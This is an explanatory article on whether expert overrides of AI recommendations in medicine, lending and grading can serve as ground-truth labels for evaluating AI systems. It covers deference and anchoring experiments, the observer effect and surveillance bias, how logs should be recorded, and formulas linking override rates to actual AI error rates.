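# Expert overrides as labels for evaluating AI outputs, and how expert bias can become ground truth

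## What an override records and why it is proposed as a label

Many AI systems used in professional work give advice and leave the decision to an expert. A program suggests a treatment, a credit decision or a grade, and a doctor, loan officer or teacher either accepts the suggestion or *overrides* it by doing something else. Software can log each override, and some researchers now propose using these logs to evaluate AI systems, counting an output as wrong if the expert rejected it. This makes the expert's decision the standard of correctness. The method is therefore only as good as the experts' judgment when they disagree with the AI, and it is especially weak if many of them make the same mistake.

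*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), by Singh, Gupta and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case. A 67-year-old patient with heart failure sees a primary care clinician. Guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%, so an AI platform recommends starting one. The clinician rejects the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist.

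Four things are easy to confuse here. The output is the recommendation to start the drug. The expert's decision is the referral. The true state of the case is whatever makes the recommendation right or wrong for this patient, such as kidney function and blood potassium. The downstream outcome is what happens later, such as a hospital admission within 90 days.

The log records the output and the decision as soon as the clinician clicks. It records the patient's true state only in part, because the patient may have told the clinician something that never reached the chart. The outcome of the referral comes weeks or months later, and nobody will find out what the drug would have done in the meantime. Singh and colleagues point out that the patient might have ended up in hospital whenever the treatment began, so even a bad outcome is weak evidence against the clinician's decision.

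### Overrides, labels and ground truth

An override is an expert's decision to reject or change an AI output after seeing it. If the clinician and the program each produce a plan without access to the other's, a difference between the plans is a disagreement but not an override. A *modification* is an override that keeps part of the output, such as starting the drug but only after a second blood test. *Acceptance* is the decision to let the output stand, whether or not the expert examined it. The log entry is usually the same whether a doctor checked the kidney results or clicked through without reading.

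An *outcome label* is a recorded value that an evaluation treats as showing whether an AI output was right or wrong. Despite its name, the label can come from a panel's verdict or the override log as well as from a downstream outcome such as hospital admission. The source of the labels is the *reference standard*, and people call it *ground truth* when they assume it is correct.

The assumption that a benchmark's existing answers are correct is often too generous. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) rechecked the 1,047 test answers in MedCalc, a clinical benchmark. Automated agents recomputed the answers and reached a high-confidence result in 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the agents' final label was "N/A". At least 27.3% of the original answers were therefore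 probably wrong. This figure is an estimate because the recheck was also automated, but a system with a perfect score on the original answers would have reproduced many mistakes.

Labels written by hand have the same problem. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a study of which permissions an AI agent needs for a given task, one expert labelled 60 records without seeing the language model's answers. The first set of scores treated those labels as ground truth. The same expert then reviewed the disagreements, found that some came from errors in the labels, and computed a second set of scores from the corrected labels. The paper acknowledges that the expert was reviewing their own work. It says the first labelling was done blind because people who see a machine's answer before giving their own tend to drift towards it. The same drift can affect overrides, because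 an expert makes an override after seeing the machine's answer.

### Why evaluators want to use them

Those 60 records were a tenth of the data set. Singh and colleagues estimate that a platform with 50 clinicians would log between 500,000 and 750,000 responses to AI recommendations in six months through ordinary work. They call the figures illustrative, and the count includes acceptances as well as overrides, but a panel of paid reviewers could not produce nearly as many.

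Overrides are also attractive as labels because of who makes them. A clinician who overrides a recommendation has training and is responsible for a patient, whereas the people who compare chatbot answers for an AI developer may know little about the subject and face no consequences for bad choices. Overrides also come from the cases the system handles in use, which may differ considerably from those in its validation study. Finally, they are available immediately, while an evaluator may have to wait 30 days for blood pressure results and 90 or more for admissions data, and a mortgage can take years to go into default.

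Many hospitals have little besides overrides for judging AI outputs. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, write that many AI tools in radiology run with limited monitoring, which leaves clinicians to work out which outputs to rely on. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 2025. If radiologists are already deciding which outputs to rely on, it seems wasteful not to record their decisions.

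In *Healthcare AI's next challenge isn't adoption. It's reliability*, Bari, an executive at the data company iMerit, recalls a meeting at which a health system was deciding whether to renew its contract for a decision-support tool. The tool had done well in its validation study and had FDA clearance, but the chief medical officer opened the override log and found that users had manually reversed more than 40% of its recommendations. This is a vendor's anecdote, and Bari does not name the hospital, but a rate that high would understandably matter to people deciding on a contract.

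### Tempest-Walters's "AI epidemiology"

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) makes the more elaborate of two recent proposals. Epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer long before anyone could trace what tobacco smoke does to DNA. Tempest-Walters wants to study AI failures the same way, without examining the model's internals, by recording many exchanges between experts and AI systems in a standard form and looking for features associated with failure.

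In the latest version of the proposal, the record of each exchange has eight fields. The first three are the mission, the conclusion and the justification. In one of the paper's examples, the mission is to assess a mortgage application from someone with a credit score of 550, the conclusion is to reject it, and the justification is based on the lender's underwriting threshold. A second language model, acting as judge, then fills in three scores, each of them low, medium or high. Risk level is the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. Policy alignment is how well the conclusion fits the institution's rules or guidelines, and evidential alignment is how well the available evidence supports the factual claims in the justification. The last two fields record whether the expert overrode the output and what the expert put in its place, which is called the corrective option. The software fills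 in all eight fields without any extra typing by the expert.

The first version, from December 2025, relied on overrides much more than the current one does. It counted an output as failed if an expert overrode it, or if an expert accepted it and the outcome was bad. The flaw in this rule becomes clear when one lists the possible combinations of expert decision and outcome.

| Expert's decision | What happened next | Verdict on the output | What anyone learned about the output |
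|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode it | The patient did well | Failed | Little: the alternative went well, and nobody tried the output |
| Overrode it | The patient did badly | Failed | Little: the alternative went badly, and nobody tried the output |
| Accepted it | The patient did badly | Failed | Something, though another cause may explain the harm |
| Accepted it | The patient did well | Not failed | Something, though the patient might have recovered anyway |

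The second row is awkward because the rule counts a failure against the machine when the expert rejected its plan and the patient got worse on the expert's plan instead. Outcomes can count against an output that the expert accepted, but the rule treats a rejected output as a failure whatever the outcome.

The first version also used the accumulated overrides to warn users when a new output resembled ones that experts had overridden before. This would be useful if the earlier experts were right. But if the consultants in one hospital regularly reject a treatment that works, each rejection adds a failure to the treatment's record, and the resulting warning encourages the next consultant to reject it too. Tempest-Walters discusses the possibility that an expert's error becomes ground truth in section 6 of the first version.

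The evidence at that stage was a feasibility study in ophthalmology with three cases and one consultant. It found agreement on 17 of 18 assessments (94%). In one case, the consultant overrode a treatment plan that GPT-5 had proposed. Under the failure rule, the plan counted as a failure, although the study recorded no outcome for that case to show whether the plan or the consultant was right.

A study of three cases and one consultant cannot support much, and its statistics make the result look firmer than it is. The study reported agreement as intraclass correlation coefficients, but the figures are the shares of assessments that matched. A true intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between cases, and it can be close to zero even when the scores nearly always match. In Tempest-Walters's later work, a judge model rated the risk level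 of 57 treatment plans twice. Its two ratings matched for 88% of the plans, but the intraclass correlation was 0.16. Nearly all the plans (52 of 57) fell into the high-risk category, and a judge that rated every plan high-risk without reading it would have matched itself every time.

### The revision of 2026

The journal *AI & Society* accepted a heavily revised version in July 2026 that reverses the first version's position on overrides. The revision uses downstream outcomes as the primary test of whether the scores are meaningful. It no longer uses overrides as a test, because experts see the alignment scores while they decide and the interface invites an override when either score is medium or low. A low score may therefore cause the override that would then seem to confirm it.

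Tempest-Walters now sets out three stages. The first is to show that judge models can score consistently in real institutions, with a target intraclass correlation of at least 0.75. The second is to test whether the scores flag outputs that human raters would also mark down, and whether institutions can use the patterns. In the third, researchers would link the records to outcome data that banks and hospitals already collect. If outputs with high scores keep turning out badly, the scoring rules need repair. This stage has not begun, and the paper states that it reports no evidence on outcomes.

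Under the scheme, the institution still monitors overrides and should investigate when experts override the system unusually often in one kind of task. Tempest-Walters thinks the corrective options are even more valuable, because they show what experts preferred and why. The claim about overrides is more modest than it was in December 2025. A high override rate now shows only that the experts' judgments differ from the system's outputs, and the institution has to find out why.

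The revision replaces the ophthalmology study with a demonstration on published material. Labinsky and colleagues had collected treatment plans for 20 fictional rheumatology patients from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. Tempest-Walters took 19 of the patients and had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score all 57 plans twice against the European guidelines for each disease. The intraclass correlation was 0.83 for policy alignment and 0.77 for evidential alignment, so the judge was fairly consistent. The paper leaves checking the judge's accuracy to later work. The demonstration also involved no live overrides. The board had written its plans independently, and Tempest-Walters reconstructed the override field from the places where the board's plans differed from the models' plans.

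### Overrides as preferences

Singh and colleagues treat an override as the kind of comparison used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. In that method, people pick the answer they prefer from two, and training moves the model towards answers of that sort. A clinician who refers a patient to cardiology when the program recommended a drug has in effect stated that she prefers the referral for this patient under these conditions. Singh and colleagues think such overrides are good data because an expert states the preference, the choice has real consequences, and the outcome can be checked later. They think this data is thrown away when overrides are read as a sign that alerts are a nuisance, which is the usual reading for medication alerts, where doctors' override rates range from 46% to 96% across studies. They do not claim that every override shows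 a bad recommendation. Much of their paper describes a learning model that gives some clinicians' overrides more weight than others', but they have not yet published tests of it.

### Either side may be wrong

Even an expert's preference can be mistaken. The clinician in the heart-failure case may have refused the drug because the patient's potassium was too high, because she had never started anyone on it, or because her clinic earns more from a referral. The log entry would be the same in each case. Similarly, the 40% in Bari's story could result from a poor tool or from a decent tool used by staff with settled habits.

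In three of the 19 rheumatology cases, the judge model gave the specialists' plan high marks for both policy and evidence, and gave GPT-4's plan low marks for both. In one case, a patient with lupus, the marks were reversed. An evaluator who took the specialists' plan as ground truth would have marked GPT-4 wrong in that case too. But the judge model gives credit only for what it finds in the guideline, and Tempest-Walters notes that much of the specialists' reasoning drew on evidence from outside it. The specialists may therefore have been right about the lupus patient, and only a downstream outcome could begin to show whether they were.

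Planted errors give firmer evidence because the researchers know where they are. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, asked experts how far they agreed with correct outputs and with outputs containing planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They could also revise their own ratings, and they did so about as often after a correct output (17%) as after a wrong one (21%), so even an expert who notices an error may not act on it. Correct outputs were more common in the study, with 960 individual ratings compared with 312 for planted errors. If the disagreement rates hold across those counts, the experts disagreed about 137 times with a wrong output and 96 times with a correct one. An evaluator who logged every disagreement as an AI error would have been wrong about two times in five, and would have treated the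 output as correct in about 175 ratings of planted errors.

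## Recording expert decisions so that they can be interpreted

*EduPanel* could measure how often a disagreement was mistaken because its errors had been planted. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. If a log stores only "accepted" or "overridden", an evaluator can't tell a doctor who spotted a dangerous dose from one who was in a hurry. A fuller record will rarely settle who was right, but it can narrow down why the expert disagreed. The software has to collect this information at the time, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what a clinician thought before seeing the recommendation.

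### What to store for each case

The table shows a completed record of this kind, with invented entries, for the heart-failure patient from the previous section. The clinician is now a nurse practitioner two years out of training.

| Item | Entry in this case | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | "Refer to cardiology", entered before the recommendation appeared | Seeing whether the output changed the clinician's mind |
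| Output and display | Start an SGLT2 inhibitor; confidence 85%; short explanation; no warning; software and guideline versions | Knowing what the clinician was reacting to |
| Final decision | Rejected | Telling a refusal from a partial change |
| Alternative chosen | Referral to a cardiologist | Knowing what the clinician preferred |
| Reason | "Not comfortable initiating", picked from a short menu | Separating doubts about the drug from doubts about prescribing it |
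| Who decided | Nurse practitioner, two years after training, alone | Comparing people with different experience |
| Time spent | 12 seconds, without opening the kidney results | Finding decisions that nobody thought about |
| Later reversals | The cardiologist started the same drug five weeks later | Correcting the first reading of the decision |

An evaluator who saw only the third row would count this case against the AI. Given the whole record, it is more likely that the recommendation was reasonable and that the patient waited five weeks because the nurse had never prescribed the drug.

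Singh and colleagues propose a similar record. It holds the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response, the action taken, the clinician's identity and the organization's payment arrangement. The software adds the patient's outcome weeks later. Neither this record nor Tempest-Walters's eight fields include the expert's first judgment or the time spent.

A rejection shows a clinician's preference between two options only if the record includes what the clinician chose instead. Clinicians often reject a recommendation on one screen and act on another, so Singh and colleagues want the software to link each rejection to the clinician's next action for the same patient. For a modified prescription, they would store the drug, dose, route and frequency separately. A doctor who keeps the drug but halves the dose has mostly agreed with the output, and a free-text note could easily obscure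 that agreement.

The record should include how the AI's advice was displayed, because the display affects the expert's decision. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore log different override rates because only one shows explanations. Tempest-Walters would also record the policies and evidence in force at the time of each decision, since a recommendation that broke last year's guideline may comply with this year's.

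Time spent is the hardest item to interpret. Twelve seconds is probably too short to weigh a new heart drug, unless the nurse had studied the chart beforehand. A long review is only limited evidence of a sound decision. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people without specialist knowledge researched an AI system's answers online and afterwards were more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

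Singh and colleagues think that clinicians who see dozens of recommendations an hour would find even ten seconds of form-filling for each one intolerable, so they allow only one or two clicks. But software can automatically record the display, the versions, the clinician's identity, the time and any later orders, so only the reason and the first judgment require extra effort from the expert.

### How the definition changes the count

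Whether an expert counts as having overridden an output depends on when one stops tracking what the expert does. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied drug warnings in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. When a physician entered an order that the software classified as unsuitable, for instance because of the patient's kidney function, a warning appeared next to it. The physician did not have to respond, and the log counted the warning as overridden if the order went through unchanged.

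Park and colleagues sampled 382 warnings of 20 frequently overridden kinds. According to the log, physicians had overridden 200 of them and heeded 182. The researchers then read the patients' records and also counted a warning as overridden if an identical order was entered for the same patient within 48 hours. This raised the number of overrides from 200 to 355, or 92.9% of the sample. For at least 155 of the 182 warnings logged as heeded (85%), the physician had dropped the order when the warning appeared and later entered it again.

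The researchers had picked warnings that physicians often override, so the 92.9% is not the hospital's general override rate. The same team had reported a rate of 61.9% in an earlier study based on the log alone. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to the new definition, the choice of warnings, and a change in the drug database behind them. The comparison within the 382 cases shows the effect of the definition more clearly, because it applies both definitions to the same warnings.

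The 48-hour window may not be the right one. A physician might delete an order, check the kidney results, find them acceptable and enter the order again. The warning was meant to prompt that check, but the wider definition still counts an override. The patient's condition may also have changed by the second day. The safest practice is to store the deletion, the lab result and the new order with their times, rather than only a yes or no based on the programmer's definition of an override. Evaluators can then try several definitions and report how much the count changes.

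Acceptances need the same follow-up, because a clinician may accept a recommended drug and cancel it the next morning after a call from the pharmacist.

### Five kinds of override

Once the evaluator knows that an expert overrode the AI, they still have to work out what that implies about the output. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types by the source of the disagreement.

In a *context* override, the clinician knows something that is missing from the system's data. For example, the patient may have said that he stopped taking his tablets months ago, while the chart still lists them. The recommendation may then be sensible given the data but wrong for him. The system needs better information, and changing how it weighs the information it already has could make its recommendations worse.

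A *judgment* override is a disagreement about the same facts. Singh and colleagues give the example of an experienced internist who sees a potassium level of 5.6 and refuses to start the SGLT2 inhibitor. Of the five types, this one bears most directly on the quality of the recommendation, but the internist may be the one who is mistaken.

*Workflow* overrides are almost no evidence of whether the output was right. For example, a clinician agrees that the patient should start the drug but puts it off for a week because she has no time to explain it during the visit. Singh and colleagues exclude these overrides from their training data, though they may still interest whoever schedules the recommendations.

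A *protocol* override happens when a local rule takes precedence over the AI's recommendation, as when a clinic requires a cardiologist to approve heart-failure drugs. The recommendation did not account for the rule, which is a defect in that clinic. However, the override does not show whether the drug would help the patient, and the rule may be out of date.

The nurse practitioner in the table made a *capability* override. He had never started a patient on the drug and did not trust himself to do so safely, though he did not dispute the evidence for it. If many of his colleagues are in the same position, they will often reject a sound recommendation, and the remedy is to help the staff prescribe the drug.

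Clinicians do not usually say which type of override they have made, so Singh and colleagues would have a system infer it from several clues. One clue is what the clinician chose instead. A different dose of the same drug suggests context or judgment, while a referral suggests a protocol or a lack of confidence. The system would also consider the clinician's history, because someone who rejects the same kind of advice for every patient is probably not responding to the details of each case. Other clues are how colleagues respond to similar recommendations and any reason the clinician picked from a menu. Since these clues often conflict, the system would give each override a probability for every type.

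The menu of reasons is worth having even though the answers are noisy. The Seoul system did not ask for reasons, and in six of the 382 cases the reviewers could not decide whether the physician had responded appropriately. But people may not know their own reasons or may prefer not to state them, and few clinicians would select a financial motive, such as a referral that pays better, even if the menu listed it.

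Singh and colleagues have no separate override type for payment incentives or local habits. They treat both as part of a clinician's capability, under the heading of alignment with good outcomes for patients. In a log, however, an experienced doctor's habitual referral closely resembles a judgment override, the type that counts most heavily against the output. Comparison with colleagues can also mislead. If most skilled clinicians accept a recommendation and one rejects it, the system will tend to rate her as lacking skill, even though she may be the first to notice a problem.

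### Why an acceptance is weak evidence

Singh and colleagues describe another early-career clinician who accepts the SGLT2 recommendation without critically evaluating it, as she does with 95% of all recommendations. An experienced internist accepts the same recommendation after checking the kidney results and the potassium level. The log records two experts agreeing with the AI, although only the internist evaluated the recommendation.

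How much an acceptance is worth depends on a ratio. Take the share of correct outputs that experts accept and divide it by the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is correct by this number:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate for correct outputs ÷ acceptance rate for wrong outputs)

If a clinician accepts 95% of outputs whether they are right or wrong, her acceptance carries no information about correctness. The ratio of her acceptance rate for correct outputs to her acceptance rate for incorrect ones is 1. In *EduPanel*, experts let 90% of the correct outputs and 56% of the planted errors stand, a ratio of about 1.6. If 80% of a system's outputs are correct (odds of 4 to 1), acceptance by experts like these raises the probability that an output is correct to about 87%. An evaluator who marks every accepted output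 as correct would be wrong about 13% of the time.

Experts do better when the errors are large. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 38 intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the doses. The doctor also decided whether to stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with sudden overdoses or underdoses.

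The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They therefore accepted 71% of the safe recommendations and 17% of the unsafe ones, a ratio of about 4.2. With the same starting point of 80%, an acceptance would raise the chance that the output was correct to 94%. This is probably close to the best one can expect, because Festor and colleagues designed the unsafe doses to look inappropriate to most clinicians, and an independent panel confirmed that they did. A slightly wrong dose would be much harder to catch.

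Doctors in the experiment also asked for a second or senior opinion, a response that accept, modify and reject do not cover. They did this in 57% of trials after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 36% after a safe one. A log needs to record these requests and who made the final decision. Colleagues can also talk a doctor into an unsafe decision. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" had three attempts to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors who had stopped the unsafe recommendation gave in and accepted it.

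### Experiments on deference

The results are less reassuring for subtler errors. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts correct a machine as readily as they correct a person. More than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed a piece of student work in their own subject, along with a checklist of which parts were right and wrong. Each teacher also saw a deliberately incorrect score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers reviewed work that deserved an 8, and others reviewed work that deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the score came from either an AI system or a human colleague, then measured how far the teacher's final mark was from the correct one.

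When the score was too harsh, teachers who saw it labeled as an AI's corrected it to a score that was, on average, 22% further from the right one than teachers who saw it labeled as a colleague's. When the score was too generous, the label made no statistically detectable difference. Teachers apparently took harsh scoring as a sign that the AI was competent. The ability and responsibility they attributed to it accounted for more than half of the effect in the harsh condition. That explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomized the labels but not the teachers' impressions.

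The checklist made it fairly easy for the teachers to work out the right mark and correct the scores. Ordinary grading is more ambiguous and more rushed, which might make teachers defer more or rely more on their own view. The study also covers only one task in one country.

For an override log, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. If teachers leave more of the AI's harsh errors uncorrected, the AI grader will look less harsh in the log than it is. An evaluator also cannot simply treat the corrected marks as the right answers. Because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, a teacher may raise the AI's 5 to a 6 when the work deserves an 8, leaving the mark two points too low.

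Asking experts whether they trust the system would not have revealed their deference to it. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), the teachers rated the AI lower than a human colleague for fairness, competence and accountability, and most did not want to use it. Deference was strongest among younger, better-educated and more technically confident teachers, whom a school might well choose as reviewers.

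In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave participants questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Before answering, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the 37.7% that the model reached alone. But the improvement came mainly from questions the model had answered correctly, where human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

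Overall, the suggestions did not lower accuracy on questions the model got wrong, and people benefited from the correct ones. But they did not become reliably better at catching the model's mistakes. The researchers' reading of individual responses suggests why. On tedious questions, some participants used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it, and participants tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second was right. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might do better on questions in their own field.

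Specialists can still miss an AI's errors, even as evidence against it builds up. DHInsights, a health-technology site, reports on experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which an AI had wrongly classified fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. In the second experiment, the treatment did nothing and patients recovered at the same rate with or without it, but the doctors did not notice. If this happens in practice, an evaluator cannot conclude that an accepted output was right just because no one later reversed it.

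Experts can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists did this, and that seeing AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. A log from such radiologists would contain too many overrides, while a log from the Greek teachers would contain too few corrections of harsh marks. No standard adjustment for experts' bias for or against AI fits every log, so evaluators have to measure the bias in the setting that produced the decisions.

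### When the screen or the stakes cause the override

Some overrides reflect the conditions of the expert's review more than the output. For example, seeing a low alignment score on the screen can itself prompt an expert to override the output, which Tempest-Walters calls the *observer effect*.

Suppose software assigns low scores at random to 500 of 1,000 outputs, so the scores contain no information. Experts override 5% of the high-scoring outputs. They look harder at the low-scoring ones, become doubtful and override 20%. The log then contains 25 overrides of high-scoring outputs and 100 of low-scoring ones, and an evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that low-scoring outputs are four times as likely to fail.

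The interface in Tempest-Walters's proposal would strengthen the effect. In the paper's flow chart, an output with two high scores goes straight to the expert's sign-off, and the software records "no" in the override field. The interface would therefore create part of the link between low scores and overrides.

Downstream outcomes, the test that Tempest-Walters now prefers, may take years to appear. In the meantime, an evaluator could pick a random sample of cases, hide the score until the expert has entered a decision, and then show it so that the expert can reconsider. The evaluator can then compare the score with a first decision that it did not influence, and the expert still gets the warning before acting.

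*Surveillance bias* arises when experts examine some cases, usually the high-stakes ones, more carefully than others and so find more of the errors in them. A system might be wrong in 100 of 1,000 high-stakes cases and 100 of 1,000 routine ones. If experts catch 80 of the errors in the first group and 30 in the second, and never override a correct output, the override rates are 8% and 3%. The system then seems to perform much worse on high-stakes cases, although its error rate is 10% in both groups. The greater danger is in the routine cases, where the log records 70 missed errors as acceptances.

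Tempest-Walters would compare override rates within each risk level, which helps when cases are spread across the levels. In the rheumatology demonstration, nearly every plan was high-risk. Attention also varies among cases with the same risk level, for instance between the start and end of a shift. Time spent is an imperfect measure of attention, but evaluators can use it to check whether experts click fastest through the categories with few overrides.

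### Whether to ask for the expert's judgment first

The most direct protection against deference is to ask experts for their own decision before showing them the output. Researchers often do this. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) had 372 Danish primary care physicians diagnose and choose treatment for described cases of urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, physicians who saw an AI suggestion before forming their own judgment became noticeably more likely to defer to it.

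Recording the expert's first judgment turns the two possible entries in a simple log into four. In the table's example, the AI recommends starting the drug.

| First judgment | Final decision | Simple log | What the fuller record adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the drug | Start the drug | Accepted | The expert reached the same answer independently |
| Refer | Start the drug | Accepted | The output persuaded the expert, or the expert deferred to it |
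| Refer | Refer | Overridden | The expert saw the output and kept to the original plan |
| Start the drug | Refer | Overridden | Something after the first judgment, such as a warning score or a new test result, changed the expert's mind |

An expert who switches towards the AI's answer may be right to do so. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the model's suggestions answered more accurately than people who did not. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of the 228 trials after seeing the recommendation. If the expert's first judgment is recorded, evaluators can identify these changed answers and avoid treating them as independent second opinions.

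An independent judgment can still be poor. The intensive care doctors prescribed widely different doses before they saw any AI advice, although they had the same information about each patient. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* makes a similar point about people who grade language models' answers. Grading first avoids anchoring, but the task is slow and difficult, and the grader has no support. Graders also interpret the same instructions differently and revise their criteria as they go. The essay suggests asking experts which facts a good answer must contain, then having software check answers for them. That would work more easily for written reports than for a decision about whether to start a drug.

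The main obstacle is time. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients receives 400 to 600 recommendations a week. If stating a first judgment takes 30 seconds, 500 of them would take more than four hours a week. No clinic would agree to that, and clinicians under that pressure would soon type whatever let them move on.

Asking for a first judgment in one case out of 20 would take each clinician about 12 minutes a week. On a platform with 50 clinicians, this would still produce around 32,500 first judgments in six months. The software should choose the cases at random before the clinician opens them, since clinicians would probably pick the easy ones themselves. It could select high-stakes recommendations more often, as long as it records each case's probability of selection so that the evaluator can correct for the uneven sampling.

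Some systems record the first judgment without asking an extra question. In the Seoul emergency department, the first judgment was the order the physician had already entered when the warning appeared. The extra question is needed mainly where the AI's output appears first, as on a platform that opens each patient's page with a list of recommendations.

People who have already committed to an answer will probably defer less than usual, so the sampled cases understate deference in the rest. Random selection makes it possible to estimate by how much. If clinicians override 12% of recommendations in the sampled cases and 7% in the others, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, then seeing the recommendation first prevents about five overrides per hundred cases. Determining whether those five would have been corrections or mistakes requires evidence beyond the log about which outputs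 were wrong.

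## Measuring how often an override marks a real error

Suppose an evaluator has evidence of which outputs in a sample were correct, perhaps because independent reviewers have gone through the charts. The share of wrong outputs that experts override is their *override sensitivity*, s. The share of correct outputs that they override is their *false override rate*, f. Together with the system's error rate, e, these two numbers determine how often an override marks a real error.

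### Why the labels get worse as the system improves

Overrides come from two groups of outputs. A share e of the outputs are wrong, and experts override a share s of those. The remaining 1 − e are correct, and experts override a share f of them by mistake. The override rate, r, is the sum of the two contributions:

r = es + (1 − e)f

Only the first term counts overrides of wrong outputs, so the chance that an overridden output was wrong is:

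es ÷ r

Suppose experts override 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones (s = 0.6 and f = 0.05). The table shows what they would do with 10,000 outputs from systems of different quality.

| AI error rate | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Overrides that mark real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 400 | 16% | 75% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 10.5% | 57% |
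| 5% | 300 | 475 | 7.75% | 39% |
| 2% | 120 | 490 | 6.1% | 20% |

The experts are equally good in every row, but their overrides become less reliable as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to reject by mistake. At an error rate of 20%, three in four overrides mark a real error, while at 2% only one in five does. Most overrides are mistaken once the error rate falls below f ÷ (s + f), which is 7.7% here. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, since most positive results are false alarms.

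The override rate is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Between the top and bottom rows, the system's errors fall by 90%, but the override rate falls by only 62%. Treating the override rate as the error rate would make the worst system look somewhat better than it is and the best system look three times as bad as it is.

With experts like those in *EduPanel* (s = 0.44 and f = 0.10), most overrides would be mistaken if the error rate were below about 19%.

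Both s and f will probably change as the system improves. Developers tend to fix obvious errors first, so the remaining errors are harder to spot, which lowers s. Experts who come to trust the system may also reject fewer correct outputs, which lowers f and makes an override more likely to mark a real error. But the gain may be small. If s fell to 0.4 and f to 0.02, only 29% of overrides would mark real errors at an error rate of 2%.

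### Working back to the error rate

An evaluator who knows s and f can rearrange the first formula to estimate the error rate from the override rate:

e = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For the experts in the table, an override rate of 7.75% gives an estimated error rate of 0.0275 ÷ 0.55, or 5%, which matches the true rate.

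The formula fails when s equals f, because it then divides by zero. Experts who override right and wrong outputs equally often produce the same override rate whatever the error rate is, so the log contains no information about the error rate. When s and f are close, small errors in r become large errors in e. For the experts in the table, an error of one percentage point in r shifts the estimate by 1.8 points. If s were 0.15 instead of 0.6, the shift would be 10 points.

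A wrong value for f matters most when the system makes few errors. In the bottom row, the override rate is 6.1% and the true error rate is 2%. An evaluator who thinks f is 3% will estimate the error rate at 5.4%, and one who thinks f is 7% will get a negative number. Even with exact values for s and f, a log of 1,000 decisions would give a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way, which is larger than the true error rate.

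An estimate below 0% or above 100% means that something is wrong with the inputs or that the sample is too small. But values of s and f from another hospital, or from before a software update, can easily give a believable estimate that is wrong. Even a correct estimate shows only how many outputs were wrong, not which overrides were mistaken, so it can't be used to correct individual labels. Finding s and f requires an audit of accepted outputs as well as overridden ones.

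### What reviewers found in drug alerts

Researchers have checked overrides most often for drug alerts. Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the prescriber's choice is similar to that of an expert reviewing AI output. When a prescription triggers an alert, the prescriber either changes the prescription or overrides the alert.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Where researchers had assessed the overrides, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, meaning that the prescriber had good reason to override the alert. The share depended heavily on the type of alert, ranging from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergies and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions.

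Part of that spread comes from which overrides each study examined. Two studies of intensive care units, both begun in mid-2016, found that 0% and 82% of interaction alert overrides were appropriate. But the study that found 0% examined only overrides that prescribers had explained as "inaccurate warning".

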